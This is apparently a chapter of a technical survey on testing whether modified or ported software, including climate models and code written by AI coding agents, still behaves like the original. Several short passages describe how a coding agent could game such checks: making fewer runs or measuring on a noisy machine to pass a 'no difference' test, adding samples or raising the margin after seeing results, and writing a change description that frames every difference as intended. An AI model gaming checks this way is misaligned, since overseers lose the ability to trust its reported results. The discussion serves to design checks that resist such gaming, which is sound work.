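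More noise usually changed more answers, but in 670 of the 1,299 combinations of model, operation, number format and dataset, the number of changed answers fell at least once as noise increased. Passing at one noise level therefore doesn't guarantee passing at a lower one.

The percentages from this study describe one set of kernels and models on one type of GPU. Models with more available kernels count for more, and the same inputs were reused across trials. The noise in each number was independent of the noise in the others, whereas a real kernel's errors may follow a pattern. Wang and colleagues didn't test whether a tighter tolerance would have prevented the changes, and they don't claim that any single tolerance is safe for all models.

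### Removing the freedom to differ

Switching between kernels in normal production use can change a model's answers, so an output change isn't by itself evidence of a fault. *Deterministic LLM Inference Across GPU Kernels* (Chen, 2026) compared two such kernels for language models that store their numbers as 8-bit integers. Both kernels multiply and add integers, which is exact in any order. They then multiply the total by two scale factors and round to bfloat16, the only stage that can cause a difference. In a small Qwen3 model, the kernels' outputs were identical in 8 of 196 layers, and the model's text differed for all eight test prompts.

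Chen then planted five kinds of fault in the scaling and rounding stage. None of them moved an output further than the neighbouring bfloat16 number, and any tolerance that accepts a legitimate rounding difference must allow at least that much. Four of the five kinds passed every check in Chen's test suite, even when they affected every output.

Chen restricted the model's scale factors to powers of two to make exact equality possible, because a tighter tolerance couldn't have solved this. Multiplying by a power of two normally causes no rounding error, so the order of the multiplications stops mattering. The two kernels then matched in all 196 layers and produced identical text for all eight prompts, as they did on two larger models when only the text was compared. An exact comparison also caught the fifth fault, which cut off digits instead of rounding, whenever that fault affected the output.

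The restriction slightly changed perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by between −0.28% and +0.48%. For a service that has to reproduce earlier answers exactly, adopting the restriction may be easier than deciding which differences to accept.

### Many small changes in a row

If each version of the code behaves exactly like the one before it, the last version behaves exactly like the first. This doesn't necessarily hold when each version is only within ε of the one before it. Suppose ε is 1 and three successive versions return 100, 100.9 and 101.8. Each change passes because it shifts the result by only 0.9, but the third version differs from the first by 1.8.

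For an ordinary distance, if each of n changes stays within ε, the total difference can be as large as n × ε. Percentage changes compound, so 50 changes that each raise a result by 1% leave it about 64% too high. If 50 changes each increase a website's response time by 2%, the final response time is about 2.7 times the original.

Differences in random directions partly cancel, as rounding errors do, so fifty differences of 0.9 each would typically add up to about 6 instead of 45. But an agent trying to make code faster may repeatedly choose the same kind of shortcut, such as cutting off digits, and then the errors all go in the same direction.

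The simplest check compares each version with its predecessor. Both versions are available, and a failure points to one change. *The Kitchen Loop* (2026), which describes a system that repeatedly modifies its own code, warns that every iteration can pass its own tests while the quality of the whole gets worse. The system ends each iteration by checking that it is at least as good as before. This can prevent drift if the check is exact, but if the check allows a small loss each time, the losses can add up.

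Comparing each new version with a fixed older one, called a frozen baseline, limits the total drift on the inputs tested. The team has to keep the old version running or save its outputs, and record intended changes so that they don't show up as failures in every later comparison. *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (2026) handles intended changes sensibly when validating a benchmark made from real project histories. After each of the developers' changes, it runs the tests for that change and all earlier ones, and exempts only tests whose expected behavior a later change deliberately redefined.

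A failure against the baseline can also point to the wrong change. If nine changes have added up to a drift of 0.95 and the tolerance is 1, a tenth change that adds 0.1 will fail, even if an earlier one added 0.5. Also comparing each version with the one before it helps, because those differences show which changes caused most of the drift. But if the team replaces the baseline after every release, the measured drift restarts from zero each time, and the total drift has no limit.

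A shared error budget limits the total error and assigns part of it to each change. Suppose the heating controller may be off by 2 watts. If the new temperature calculation uses 0.9 watts and the new power calculation uses 0.5, 0.6 is left for later changes. The budget lets a team reject a change before the total is too large, and allow more error in changes that bring a large benefit. But the team has to know how much each difference affects the later steps. Counting the worst case for every change uses up the budget too quickly if the differences tend to cancel. Counting only the differences seen in tests may miss larger ones.

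For a program that makes decisions, the budget can limit the share of changed outputs and the share of negative flips. These shares can at most add up over successive changes. If two changes each cause negative flips on 1% of a fixed set of inputs, the final version has negative flips on at most 2% of those inputs compared with the original. A limit on accuracy alone wouldn't guarantee this.

Measuring these rates requires running the whole model. Wang and colleagues tried to predict them from the largest error a kernel made in isolation, using a statistical model trained on the noise experiments. They tested 21 budgets, such as at most 2% changed outputs and 1% negative flips, on samples in which half the replacements exceeded the budget. The predictor flagged between 80% and 94% of those replacements. It was less reliable at predicting accuracy losses, and under some budgets it missed more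 than a third of the replacements that lowered accuracy by over 0.5 points. Its training data also included noise experiments on the same models, and the researchers chose some details of the evaluation after looking at the results. The predictor could help decide which kernels to test first, but it can't replace testing the whole model.

### Drift in practice

In *Regression Accumulation in Multi-Turn LLM Programming Conversations*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave six older language models 542 small Python tasks. After writing an initial solution, each model had to modify it seven times without breaking earlier requirements. The researchers kept the tasks' original tests as a fixed baseline, changing only how the tests called the code when its interface changed. Depending on the model, 40% to 73% of the tasks passed fewer tests at the end than at the start. GPT-4o's average pass rate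 fell from 90.2% to 72.4%.

Of the 17.8 points GPT-4o lost, 14.3 came from two requests meant to change what the code accepted, one to reject invalid inputs and one to allow new kinds of input. A common mistake was adding checks that also rejected previously valid inputs. The three steps closest to refactoring, which were adding a cache, moving the code into a class and speeding it up, together accounted for 3.4 points. The weakest model, Llama-3.1-8B, lost 16 points in the speed-up alone.

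Ma and colleagues also tried a gate that compared each version's pass rate with that of its predecessor. If the rate fell, the model got one more attempt, starting from the last passing version. This raised the final pass rate from 75.8% to 87.9% for DeepSeek-V3, and from 31.6% to 47.3% for Llama. The gate still allowed some drift, because if the second attempt also failed, the process continued with a worse version, and the next version only had to match that lower rate. Comparing pass rates can also miss a change that breaks one test and repairs another.

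A newer model's code drifted less when the requests were all for refactoring. Peitek, Hess and Apel (2026), in *From Restructuring to Stabilization*, had GPT-5.1 improve the readability of Java programs five times in a row. In the 154 programs they tested, the share of passing tests fell by less than 1% per round. The faults were usually in edge cases, such as empty input, and a later round occasionally repaired one. The researchers didn't count changes they considered superficial, such as a reworded error message, though other programs may rely on the old wording.

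Most of the restructuring happened in the first round, and later rounds changed less and less. That is encouraging because each unnecessary edit could change the program's behavior, but the pattern may not hold for every agent. According to *Your Wish Is My Commit* (2026), when users repeatedly asked GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 to refactor, the models kept adding more code than they removed and sometimes undid and redid their own edits.

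Changes can also interact in ways that no error budget would predict. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (September 2025) describes a case from the service that runs its Claude models. To write text, a model calculates a probability for each possible next token, and the software chooses among the likely ones. On Google's TPU chips, the compiler ran some of these calculations in single precision and others in bfloat16. The results could differ on which token was most probable, and the software sometimes dropped that token. Anthropic noticed the dropped tokens in December 2024 and added a workaround.

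In August 2025, Anthropic's engineers fixed the mismatch in precision and removed the workaround, which they thought was no longer needed. But the workaround had been hiding a second bug in a fast, approximate method for finding the most probable tokens. For certain batch sizes and model configurations, the method sometimes returned completely wrong results. The bug affected Claude Haiku 3.5 and possibly two other models. It came and went depending on which operations ran before or after it, and even on whether debugging tools were on.

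Anthropic's usual evaluations didn't detect the decline users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Anthropic replaced the approximate method with an exact one, accepting a small loss of speed. It also developed evaluations that better distinguish working versions from broken ones, and planned to run quality checks continuously on the systems that serve users.

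## How can two versions be compared when no two runs agree?

Two runs of a chaotic program, such as a weather model, can start a hundred-trillionth of a degree apart and predict different storms a few weeks later. A tester can't check such a program by limiting how far individual numbers may differ, because a correct port will drift as far from the original as two runs of the original drift from each other. The tester can instead run each version many times and compare the ranges of results. Programs that draw random numbers need the same approach, and so do measurements such as response time.

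The comparison makes sense only if the variation is legitimate. A data race also makes runs disagree, so tests for races should come first.

### An ensemble of accepted runs

The Community Earth System Model (CESM) had about 1.5 million lines of code in 2015. When its developers moved it to a new computer, they used to simulate several hundred years, usually 400, compare the results with those from a trusted machine, and ask a senior climate scientist to approve them. Baker, Hammerling and colleagues replaced this with a statistical test in *A new ensemble-based consistency test for the Community Earth System Model* (2015).

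CESM gives identical output if nothing about the code, settings or computer changes, so the team has to create the variation deliberately. The test works like this:

1. Run the trusted version 151 times for one simulated year, each time changing the initial air temperature by a different random amount of about 10⁻¹⁴ degrees. These runs are the ensemble.
2. Average each of 120 output variables over the year and the globe.
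3. Combine the variables into principal components. Many variables rise and fall together, so testing each one separately would count the same surprise several times. A principal component is a weighted sum of all the variables, with weights chosen so that the components are uncorrelated across the ensemble. The test uses the first 50.
4. Run the new version three times and calculate the same components. A component fails in a run if it is more than two standard deviations from the ensemble's average.
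5. Reject the new version if at least three components each fail in at least two of the three runs.

Baker and colleagues chose these numbers by simulation so that the test would reject a harmless change only 0.5% of the time. A rough calculation gives a similar figure. If nothing has changed, a component fails in any one run about 5% of the time, and in at least two of three runs about 0.7% of the time. With 50 independent components, three or more would fail in at least two of three runs about 0.6% of the time.

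The test accepted all five changes that should have been harmless, such as using another compiler or turning off optimization. It rejected 10 of 11 changes to physical settings that climate scientists expected to alter the climate. In those ten cases, between 9 and 45 components failed, compared with at most two for the harmless changes.

The test has also found real faults. When the developers replaced CESM's sea-ice component with a newer version that wasn't supposed to change the climate, the test failed on every supported computer. The investigation found several errors that separate tests of the sea-ice code had missed.

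A failed test doesn't show where the fault is. *Making root cause analysis feasible for large code bases* (2018) describes how explaining one failure took data analysis, knowledge of the climate, experience with the code and intuition. To make such searches easier, the researchers converted about 660,000 lines of the model's code into a dependency graph.

A failed test does not necessarily mean there is a fault. Three of the eight other computers that Baker and colleagues tried failed by a small margin, and two of them passed some repeated tests and failed others. Later work traced the failures on one of the three, Mira, to an instruction that multiplies and adds with one rounding instead of two. Rounding once is normally more accurate, but it made Mira's results distinguishable from the ensemble.

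### A year or five hours?

The one change that escaped the test reduced the model's horizontal smoothing by 10%. Smoothing mainly affects small-scale features and extremes, such as heavy rain, which largely disappear in a global average over a year. In *Nine time steps*, Milroy, Baker and colleagues (2018) tried stopping the model after nine steps, about five simulated hours, and using the values at that moment. Each run took about a seventieth of the computing time of a year-long one. They built a new ensemble of 350 runs, and for most changes they made 30 new runs and tested all 4,060 sets of three.

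The short test and the year-long test agreed on 25 changes to the model, its compiler or the computer, 13 of which were harmless. The table shows changes on which the tests disagreed.

| Change | Sets rejected by the one-year test | Sets rejected by the nine-step test |
|---|---|---|
| Different random number generator | 4.7% | 99.4% |
| Different method of stepping through time | 2.5% | 100% |
| 10% less horizontal smoothing | 33.0% | 100% |
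| Bare glacier ice reflects no light | 12.8% | 96.3% |
| Surface north of 57°N reflects no light | 41.6% | 0.1% |
| A soil drainage coefficient 10,000 times as large | 30.7% | 0.1% |

The short test detected the dark glacier ice even though the change affected only 0.36% of the grid cells. It also rejected a new random number generator, which shouldn't matter for climate research. It missed the change north of 57°N because the runs start on 1 January, when that region gets almost no sunlight.

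Milroy and colleagues recommend starting with the short test and running the long one only if the short one fails. The short test did not wrongly pass any of the changes that scientists and engineers had suggested, so Milroy and colleagues had to invent the last two changes in the table to make it do so. But a coding agent might well make a mistake in code that matters only in summer. Starting some of the short runs in July would guard against this with little extra computing.

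Averaging over the globe can also hide regional differences. *HECT* (2020) argues that CESM's test loses information and so is more likely to miss changes that alter the climate. Zeman and Schär (2022), in *An ensemble-based statistical methodology to detect differences*, avoid averaging by comparing two versions at every point of a grid. They used COSMO, a regional weather and climate model, on a grid with about 10,000 points over Europe and northern Africa.

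At each point, a standard statistical test has a 5% chance of finding a difference between two identical models. Neighbouring points have similar weather, so these false positives cluster, and the share of points affected varies much more between comparisons than it would if the points were independent. Zeman and Schär therefore make two ensembles with the old version and one with the new. They compare random samples from the two old ensembles to see how many points normally differ. If the new version differs from the old one at more points than in 95% of those comparisons, they conclude that the model has changed.

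The method could detect even very small changes, but often only during the first few hours, before the model's natural variability hid them. Averaging over space made the test less sensitive to small-scale effects, such as a tiny amount of extra smoothing.

Developers can sometimes remove the variation instead. Zeman and Schär mention an earlier project that made COSMO's results identical on ordinary processors and GPUs by adding parentheses to every mathematical expression and limiting how the compiler could rearrange the code. This slowed the model by 37% on ordinary processors and 13% on GPUs, too much for regular use. A team could still use the slow build to check a port exactly, and keep the statistical test for the fast build.

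### A climate model ported by Claude Code

*Migrating a Legacy Scientific Application with an AI Coding Agent* (Ren, Shimokawabe and Yashiro, October 2026) reports one of the largest agent-made ports of a scientific program, NICAM, a global atmospheric model that Japanese researchers have developed for more than two decades. Claude Code, mainly using the model Fable 5, analyzed about 140,000 lines of Fortran and produced 35,000 lines of C++. The new code uses Kokkos, a library that lets one program run on GPUs from different makers. It is shorter partly because the agent ported only the options needed for one production setup, and the program will not run if a user selects any other option.

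The team checked the port in three tiers. In the first, they saved the inputs and outputs of each Fortran routine during a real simulation, then gave the C++ routine the same inputs. Its outputs had to match the saved ones to within a relative error of 10⁻¹³ or an absolute error of 10⁻¹². Many agreed to about 10⁻¹⁵. The team documented exceptions for intermediate values that magnify rounding errors and applied the strict limits to the routines that used those values.

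In the second tier, a person compared short runs of the whole model with the Fortran version after each stage of the port. The runs lasted 30 or 60 time steps, too short for chaos to hide a systematic error. In one of them, the infrared radiation reaching the surface was consistently wrong, although every physics routine had passed its tests. The radiation routine was correct, so more tests of it would not have found the error. The tests had taken the surface temperature from the saved Fortran data, but a complete run has to calculate it at startup, and the agent had left out that step.

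The third tier compared two ensembles of 100 runs, one from each version. The runs lasted ten simulated days and started from the same 100 slightly altered temperature fields. For each run, Ren and colleagues calculated 59 quantities, including energy and water totals and the global averages of wind and temperature, over the last five days. They expressed each result in units of the reference's natural spread:

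z = (new result − average of the Fortran runs) ÷ standard deviation of the Fortran runs

They scored each Fortran run in the same way against the other 99. In each version's ensemble, 95.3% of the 5,900 scores were between −2 and 2, and the median run had two quantities outside that range.

This is good evidence that the port has no large error in these quantities. But the share of scores within the range is not very sensitive to small errors. If every quantity in the port were off by a fifth of its natural spread, the share would fall by only about 0.4 percentage points. Ren and colleagues also compare the full distributions, which overlap closely. Zeman and Schär's results suggest that small or local faults are hard to find in global averages from days five to ten, so the first two tiers have to provide much of the assurance. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that the saved inputs for the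 routine tests don't systematically cover boundary cases.

The tokens for the port and its analysis would have cost about $5,600 at list prices. Reviewing the code was one of the main bottlenecks, because the agent wrote it faster than a person could inspect it.

### What justifies 10⁻¹³, or 10⁻⁴?

A port of a smaller model a few months earlier used a much looser limit. In *Systematic LLM Translation of Legacy Scientific Code to Differentiable Frameworks*, Lahlou, Hawkins and Gentine (2026) had agents translate a 19,000-line model of how plants and soil exchange heat, water and carbon with the air. The new version uses JAX, a Python library that can calculate how each output responds to each parameter, which makes the model much easier to tune. Each translated module had to match the original Fortran results to within a relative difference of 10⁻⁴, and the typical error on held-out inputs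 had to be below 1%.

The first of these limits is a billion times as large as NICAM's relative limit, even though both ports calculate in double precision. Chaos cannot explain the gap either, because both teams applied their limits to single routines or modules with fixed inputs.

Rounding error roughly justifies NICAM's number. In double precision, each operation adds a relative error of at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁶. If each version rounds a result up to 450 times and nothing cancels, the two can differ by at most about 10⁻¹³. A larger difference needs an explanation, and the team documented its exceptions. The absolute limit, like any other, can miss errors in small values. A routine that returns zero will pass if the correct value is below 10⁻¹².

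Rounding can't normally justify a limit of 10⁻⁴ in double precision. Suppose the original used 9.80616 for the acceleration due to gravity and the agent wrote 9.80665, another common value. A result proportional to gravity would change by 0.005%, which is within that limit but would fail NICAM's test. Some modules may need a looser limit, but that wouldn't justify using it everywhere. Two routines in the land model, for example, find their answers by repeated approximation, and two correct versions might stop at slightly different points.

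The other possible justification is that users don't need more accuracy. Nobody can measure the heat rising from an orchard to one part in ten thousand, so an error of that size in the final result would be harmless. But the limit applies to each module, and later modules may magnify the difference. Lahlou and colleagues don't explain either number. They did compare the complete model with the Fortran version over 1,488 half-hour steps at a walnut orchard in California. As with NICAM, assembling the model exposed errors that the module tests had missed, here mismatched array shapes and numbering conventions between modules.

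### Finding no difference is weak evidence

The ensemble tests start from the assumption that two versions are the same and check for evidence against it. Zeman and Schär, for example, treat a change as insignificant if their test can't reject this assumption. But a test can fail to reject it even when the versions differ, if it used too few runs. CESM's year-long test accepts the 10% cut in smoothing about two times out of three, although the nine-step test detects the change every time.

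A rule that accepts any candidate that shows no statistically significant difference therefore rewards poor testing. An agent could pass by making fewer runs, or by measuring on a busy computer where noise hides the difference. The rule can also reject a carefully tested candidate over a trivial difference, because with enough runs even a trivial difference becomes statistically significant.

Equivalence testing reverses the burden of proof. The tester first chooses a margin M, the smallest difference between the two averages that would be unacceptable. The test then assumes that the difference is unacceptable, and passes the candidate only if the data contradict this. Since the candidate could be too high or too low, there are two assumptions to reject:

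- The new average is higher than the old one by M or more.
- The new average is lower than the old one by M or more.

The candidate passes if the data reject both at the 5% level. Statisticians call this two one-sided tests. It gives the same answer as checking whether the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between −M and M. The interval is 90% because each test leaves out 5% at one end. If the real difference is M or more in either direction, the candidate has at most a 5% chance of passing. Drug regulators use this method to decide whether a generic drug delivers the same dose to the blood as the original.

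The interval shows how large a difference could remain, like the 3/n bound for a clean test run. With too few runs, the interval is wide and the candidate fails, so an agent gains nothing by testing less.

Ren and colleagues didn't set a margin for NICAM, but their ensembles are large enough to support one. With 100 runs of each version, the 90% interval for the difference in averages extends about 0.23 times the standard deviation between runs to either side of the measured difference. With a margin of half a standard deviation, a quantity would therefore pass if its measured difference were no more than a quarter of a standard deviation. CESM's three new runs would be too few for this margin, because the interval would extend almost a full standard deviation each way, even with 151 reference runs.

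Climate scientists would have to choose the margin. They might find it easier to defend one in physical units, such as 0.05 °C, than one based on the natural spread, which depends on how long the model runs and how the results are averaged. If the port has to pass for all 59 quantities, the chance of accepting an unacceptable port is still at most 5%. But the chance of rejecting a good port grows with the number of quantities, so the team may need more runs.

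Two versions can produce the same average but different distributions. For example, two simulations of a hospital queue may both give an average wait of 20 minutes, but in one of them a few patients may wait six hours. The tester can set a separate margin for each property that matters, such as the share of patients who wait more than an hour.

### Is the new version slower?

Speed is part of observable behavior if someone relies on it, and it varies even when the output doesn't. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), which covers running and evaluating language models, distinguishes three standards of reproducibility: identical output, a task score within a threshold, and measurements that agree statistically over repeated runs. It recommends using the third for response times and naming the chosen standard before the run.

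Suppose an agent has refactored a web service that takes about 200 milliseconds to answer a request, and the team will accept a change in response time of less than 2%, or 4 milliseconds. They run the old and new versions in pairs, with the same requests on the same computer, and calculate each pair's percentage difference. On average the new version is 0.8% slower, and the differences between pairs have a standard deviation of 5%.

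With 25 pairs, the standard error of the average is 5% ÷ √25 = 1%. For a 90% interval, the tester multiplies this by 1.71, the standard t-value for 25 measurements, and gets 0.8% ± 1.71%, or −0.91% to 2.51%. An ordinary test finds no significant difference, since a slowdown of 0.8% could easily be noise. But the interval extends beyond 2%, so the equivalence test doesn't pass. The table shows what would happen with more pairs if the average and standard deviation stayed the same.

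| Pairs | 90% interval for the slowdown | Ordinary test at the 5% level | Equivalence test, 2% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | −0.91% to 2.51% | No significant difference | Not shown |
| 100 | −0.03% to 1.63% | No significant difference | Equivalent |
| 400 | 0.39% to 1.21% | Significantly slower | Equivalent |

With 400 pairs, the new version is almost certainly slower, but by less than the team cares about. The two tests don't contradict each other, because one checks for any difference and the other checks whether the difference is within the tolerance. If the team doesn't mind a faster service, only the upper end of the interval has to be below 2%.

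The team should choose the margin and the number of pairs before measuring. An agent that adds pairs until the test passes, or raises the margin after seeing the result, has more than a 5% chance of getting an unacceptable change through. Alternating which version runs first also helps, because the second run of a pair may benefit from data the first left in memory.

The average can hide a slowdown that users notice. If one request in a hundred now takes 300 milliseconds instead of 200, the average rises by only 0.5%. The team can apply the same method to the 99th percentile, the time that 99% of requests stay below, but doing so will require more measurements.

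A program can also become faster overall while one part slows down. On the same type of GPU, the new NICAM finished a test in 47.3 seconds, compared with 81 seconds for the Fortran version, but its radiation calculation ran about 10% slower. When Ren and colleagues measured how speed changed with the number of GPUs, they ran each setup only once. A single run is enough to show that a program has become nearly twice as fast, but not whether a 2% change is real.

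## Can a language model judge whether two versions are equivalent?

A language model can judge two versions of a program by reading them, without running either one or proving anything. People use models this way to decide whether the versions behave alike or, after a test has found a difference, whether the difference was intended. Recent models are right about most pairs of short functions but do worse on longer programs, and a verdict of "equivalent" does not guarantee that the versions behave alike.

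### Predicting test results by reading the code

In *Agentic Code Reasoning*, Ugare and Chandra (2026) had agents compare two patches (sets of edits) meant to fix the same bug. Each agent could search and read the whole project, including its tests, for up to 100 steps. It could write small scripts to check how Python behaves but couldn't run the project's code.

In one condition, the agent reasoned however it liked and then answered yes or no. In the other, which Ugare and Chandra call semi-formal reasoning, it had to fill in a template:

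1. State what each patch changes and what the tests check.
2. For each test, trace the code with each patch applied, and say whether the test will pass and why.
3. Name a test on which the patches differ, or explain why there is none.
4. Draw a conclusion from these statements.

One pair of patches came from Django, a Python toolkit for building websites. Django had a bug in printing the last two digits of years before 1000. The first patch called format(year, "04d") to pad the year to four digits and then took the last two. The second divided the year by 100 and printed the remainder with two digits. For the year 476, both seem to give 76, and the agent without the template concluded they were equivalent.

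The agent with the template looked up the definition of "format". Python has a built-in function of that name, but this Django file defines its own, which takes precedence and expects a date. When the first patch passes this function the number 476, the program stops with an error.

Ugare and Chandra tested both conditions with Claude Opus 4.5 on 170 pairs of patches, which they had chosen to be difficult. The reported percentages correspond to 100 equivalent pairs and 70 non-equivalent ones, and to these numbers of errors:

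| | Without the template | With the template |
|---|---|---|
| Non-equivalent pairs accepted, out of 70 | 15 | 12 |
| Equivalent pairs rejected, out of 100 | 22 | 7 |
| Correct verdicts, out of 170 | 133 (78.2%) | 151 (88.8%) |
| Average number of steps | 10 | 28 |

Most of the improvement came from fewer false alarms. The agent still accepted 12 of the 70 non-equivalent pairs (17%), down from 15, and that drop could easily be chance. The gain in catching faulty code is much smaller than the gain in overall accuracy.

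A second experiment used 200 patches written by an agent running Gemini 3 Pro, half of them correct. Opus 4.5 judged each patch by comparing it with the developers' own fix, and was right 93% of the time with the template and 87% without it. A single call to the model that didn't let it explore the project reached 86%, and a simple measure of text similarity reached 73%. In the remaining errors, the judge had stopped tracing the code too early, guessed what an outside library did from its function names, or noticed a real difference but wrongly dismissed it as irrelevant to the tests.

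These figures measure something narrower than equivalence. Ugare and Chandra count two patches as equivalent if the project's tests give the same results for both, and their template limits the agent to edge cases that the tests exercise. An agent that applied this criterion perfectly would accept every behavior change that the tests miss, such as those that Dristi and Dwyer found by fuzzing. A template for checking a refactoring would have to cover every permitted input, and the 93% is weak evidence of how well an agent would do at that.

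Predicting test results is most useful when running the tests takes a lot of resources. Ugare and Chandra want to use it for training coding models, where setting up a working copy of every project is resource-intensive. But a model trained on these predictions is rewarded whenever the judge accepts a faulty patch, so training could teach it to write more patches of that kind.

### Short functions and long chains

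An earlier benchmark, *EquiBench* (Wei, Cao and colleagues, 2025), tested equivalence on all inputs. It had 2,400 pairs of programs, half of them equivalent, in six categories. Most of the labels didn't depend on a project's tests. For example, some pairs came from a compiler that had removed either code that never runs or code that does, and others came from an optimizer that had verified its own result.

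The best of 19 models, OpenAI's o4-mini, correctly judged 82.3% of the pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. It reached 96.5% in a category built by renaming variables in Python programs, but only 60.8% on GPU kernels. No model did better than 63.8% on the kernels, even though Wei and colleagues told the models to ignore rounding errors. The models often judged two kernels to be different when they computed the same thing in different ways.

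Wei and colleagues also measured how similar the two programs in each pair looked, using a plagiarism detector. The more alike the programs looked, the more often models called them equivalent, whether or not they were. This is a problem when judging refactorings, because a one-character mistake leaves the two versions looking almost identical, while a sound rewrite of a slow algorithm may share hardly a line with the original. *LLMs are Brittle to Simple Code Transformations* (2026) reports a related weakness on another benchmark, where simple changes to the form of the code changed the models' verdicts. Extra training on such pairs helped.

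Newer models do much better on short functions. *CodeWalk* (Fang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 on pairs of Java methods, giving each model one call and no tools. GPT-5.6 Sol was right on 98.8% of single pairs and Kimi K3 on 95.3%. EquiBench used different pairs, so the scores don't show exactly how much models have improved.

The researchers then made longer programs from ten pairs of methods. They chained the first method of each pair into one program and the second into another, feeding each method's output into the next. In the non-equivalent cases, exactly one of the ten pairs differed. Accuracy fell to 72.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 73.3% for Kimi K3.

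Nearly all of the new errors were false alarms. Both models still spotted almost every real difference, but they recognized only about half of the equivalent programs. Simple accumulation of errors doesn't explain this, because the models had recognized more than 97% of the equivalent single pairs, and ten independent judgments at that rate would all be right at least 74% of the time. Fang and colleagues note that a model can reject a pair after seeing one difference, but accepting it requires all ten links to match. In *QuantumSemEval*, Mondal found the same imbalance in thirteen models judging quantum programs, which detected non-equivalence reliably but had more trouble confirming equivalence.

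Some of the apparent false alarms may be real differences. Fang and colleagues kept only pairs on which human reviewers and two sets of generated tests agreed. A pair labeled equivalent could still differ on an input that nobody tried, and any of the ten pairs in a chain of ten could be mislabeled in this way.

The results also seem to conflict with the Django experiment, in which the judge missed 17% of the real differences. This is probably because Ugare and Chandra deliberately included faulty patches that looked like correct ones, and the evidence against a patch could be in another file, while the one differing pair in the Java chains was usually easy to see. A judge's error rates therefore depend heavily on the kind of fault, and a team that wants to rely on a judge should test it on faults like those its own agents make.

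### Checking the judge's reasoning

A long, orderly argument can still be wrong. When Ugare and Chandra used a similar template for questions about code, an agent traced five functions, found a real edge case and concluded that a certain check was necessary, but it missed that later code already handled the case. A reader would probably have found this wrong answer more convincing than a guess.

*Towards Verified Code Reasoning by LLMs* describes a way to mechanically check a model's reasoning about equivalence. An agent first decides whether two pieces of code are equivalent and explains why. A second call to the model translates the relevant code into simple logical statements, such as "the value of a on line 1 reaches line 3" or "line 6 runs only if c is true", and lists which variables in the two versions correspond. A logic program then checks whether these statements imply that every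 variable of interest ends with the same value in both versions.

In one example, a loop searches text for a character and continues as long as the current character isn't the end marker and the current position is within the text. Two versions run these tests in opposite orders. The agent called them equivalent because both loops cover the same positions. But if the search starts beyond the end of the text, the version that tests the character first reads memory past the end of the text. The logical statements recorded which test depended on which, so the checker detected the difference.

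The researchers tried this on 20 questions, using Gemini 2.5 Pro. The agent gave 8 wrong answers. In 6 of them it had accepted code that wasn't equivalent, and the checker caught all 6. In the other 2 it had rejected equivalent code, and the checker accepted both answers. The checker also rejected 3 of the agent's 12 correct answers. One was about a change from a "switch" statement to an equivalent series of "if" statements, which the logical vocabulary couldn't express well enough.

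The checker caught all six false acceptances, but it rarely accepted anything. It approved only 3 of the 8 equivalent pairs in the set of 20, and a checker that always answered "not equivalent" would have caught the same six errors. The researchers had also picked the questions by hand, 15 of them because the method could represent the code adequately.

A more basic gap is that nothing tests whether the logical statements are true of the code. The checker tests only whether the conclusion follows from them. If the model writes that a value reaches line 3 when it doesn't, the checker can accept a conclusion based on that false premise. The researchers leave this step to future work and suggest that ordinary program analysis tools could supply the facts. Adding it would make the method much more like the solver-based proofs described earlier, with more of their limits.

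### Was the difference intended?

If a change is purely a refactoring, any difference beyond the tolerance is unwanted. But when an agent mixes refactoring with other work, some differences are intended. A solver can't distinguish these from unwanted differences, because the intent is recorded only in what people wrote about the change.

*Regression Testing with a Natural Language Oracle* (Pradel, 2025) presents Testora, a tool that uses a language model to judge differences in behavior between two versions of code. Testora reads a pull request and asks a model for up to 40 short programs that exercise the changed functions. It runs each program on the old and new versions and repeats any run that gives different outputs, to rule out random variation. It then shows the model the remaining differences, along with the pull request's title, description and discussion.

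One pull request to SciPy, a library for scientific computing, was supposed to let an entropy estimation function accept more array types. Given the same 14 numbers, the old version returned 2.3588 and the new one 2.5285. Nothing in the description suggested that results should change, so the model classified the difference as unintended. SciPy's developers had merged the change without noticing the error and fixed it after Pradel reported it.

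Another SciPy pull request was meant to improve the precision of a calculation. The output changed from 3.4076059644443806 to 3.40760596444438, and the model correctly classified the change as intended. The two results are neighboring double-precision numbers, so a check with a sensible numerical tolerance would have treated them as equal without using a model. Testora compares the printed text exactly, so the model has to assess harmless rounding differences as well as intent.

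Pradel tested the classifier on 164 differences he had labeled by hand, 25 of them unintended. Precision is the share of flagged differences that were unintended, and recall is the share of unintended differences that the model flagged. Pradel tried asking the model only whether the difference was intended, and also tried adding four questions: whether the difference is noteworthy, whether it could be random, whether the test uses only public functions, and whether the test's inputs are valid.

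| Model | One question: precision | One question: recall | Five questions: precision | Five questions: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 24% | 91% | 58% | 60% |
| GPT-4o | 40% | 72% | 69% | 40% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 38% | 45% | 50% | 55% |

With five questions, GPT-4o-mini found about 15 of the 25 unintended differences and raised about 11 false alarms. The table also shows that the wording of the request strongly affects the verdict, since the same model found nearly all of these differences when asked another way. Testora reports a difference only if all five answers point to a problem, so each added question gives the model another chance to dismiss a real fault. The models are old, and current ones would probably do better.

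The questions also define observable behavior. The first gives a changed error message as an example of a minor difference. Treating it as minor is fine for many libraries, but not for one whose users have written programs that read its error messages.

The description of the change influences the judge just as much. If an agent writes the description after finishing the work, it can list every difference it knows about, and the judge will then find them all intended. A vague phrase such as "improve robustness" could cover almost any difference. It is safer to compare the differences with the request a person made before the agent started.

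*Behavioral Regression Detection for Pull Requests via Structured Oracles* (2026) describes ORION, a tool that first uses a pull request's title, description and a summary of its edits to determine the kind of change and which behavior should differ afterwards. All other behavior should stay the same. ORION then generates tests for the affected functions, runs them on both versions, and classifies the differences using fixed rules and a model. Determining the expected changes before running any tests should make it harder for the model to generate a justification for whatever differences the tests find.

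### Is the judge independent of the author?

A judge that makes the same mistakes as the author of the code adds little. In the Django example, whoever wrote the first patch evidently assumed that "format" meant Python's built-in function, and the judge without the template made the same assumption. It is true in most Python files, so two models that learned from similar code are likely to share it, even without any collusion.

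Using a second copy of the same model doesn't remove this risk. In the rewrite of Bun, at least 19 regressions got past the two other Claude instances that reviewed every change. Nobody has reported whether a different model would have caught more of them.

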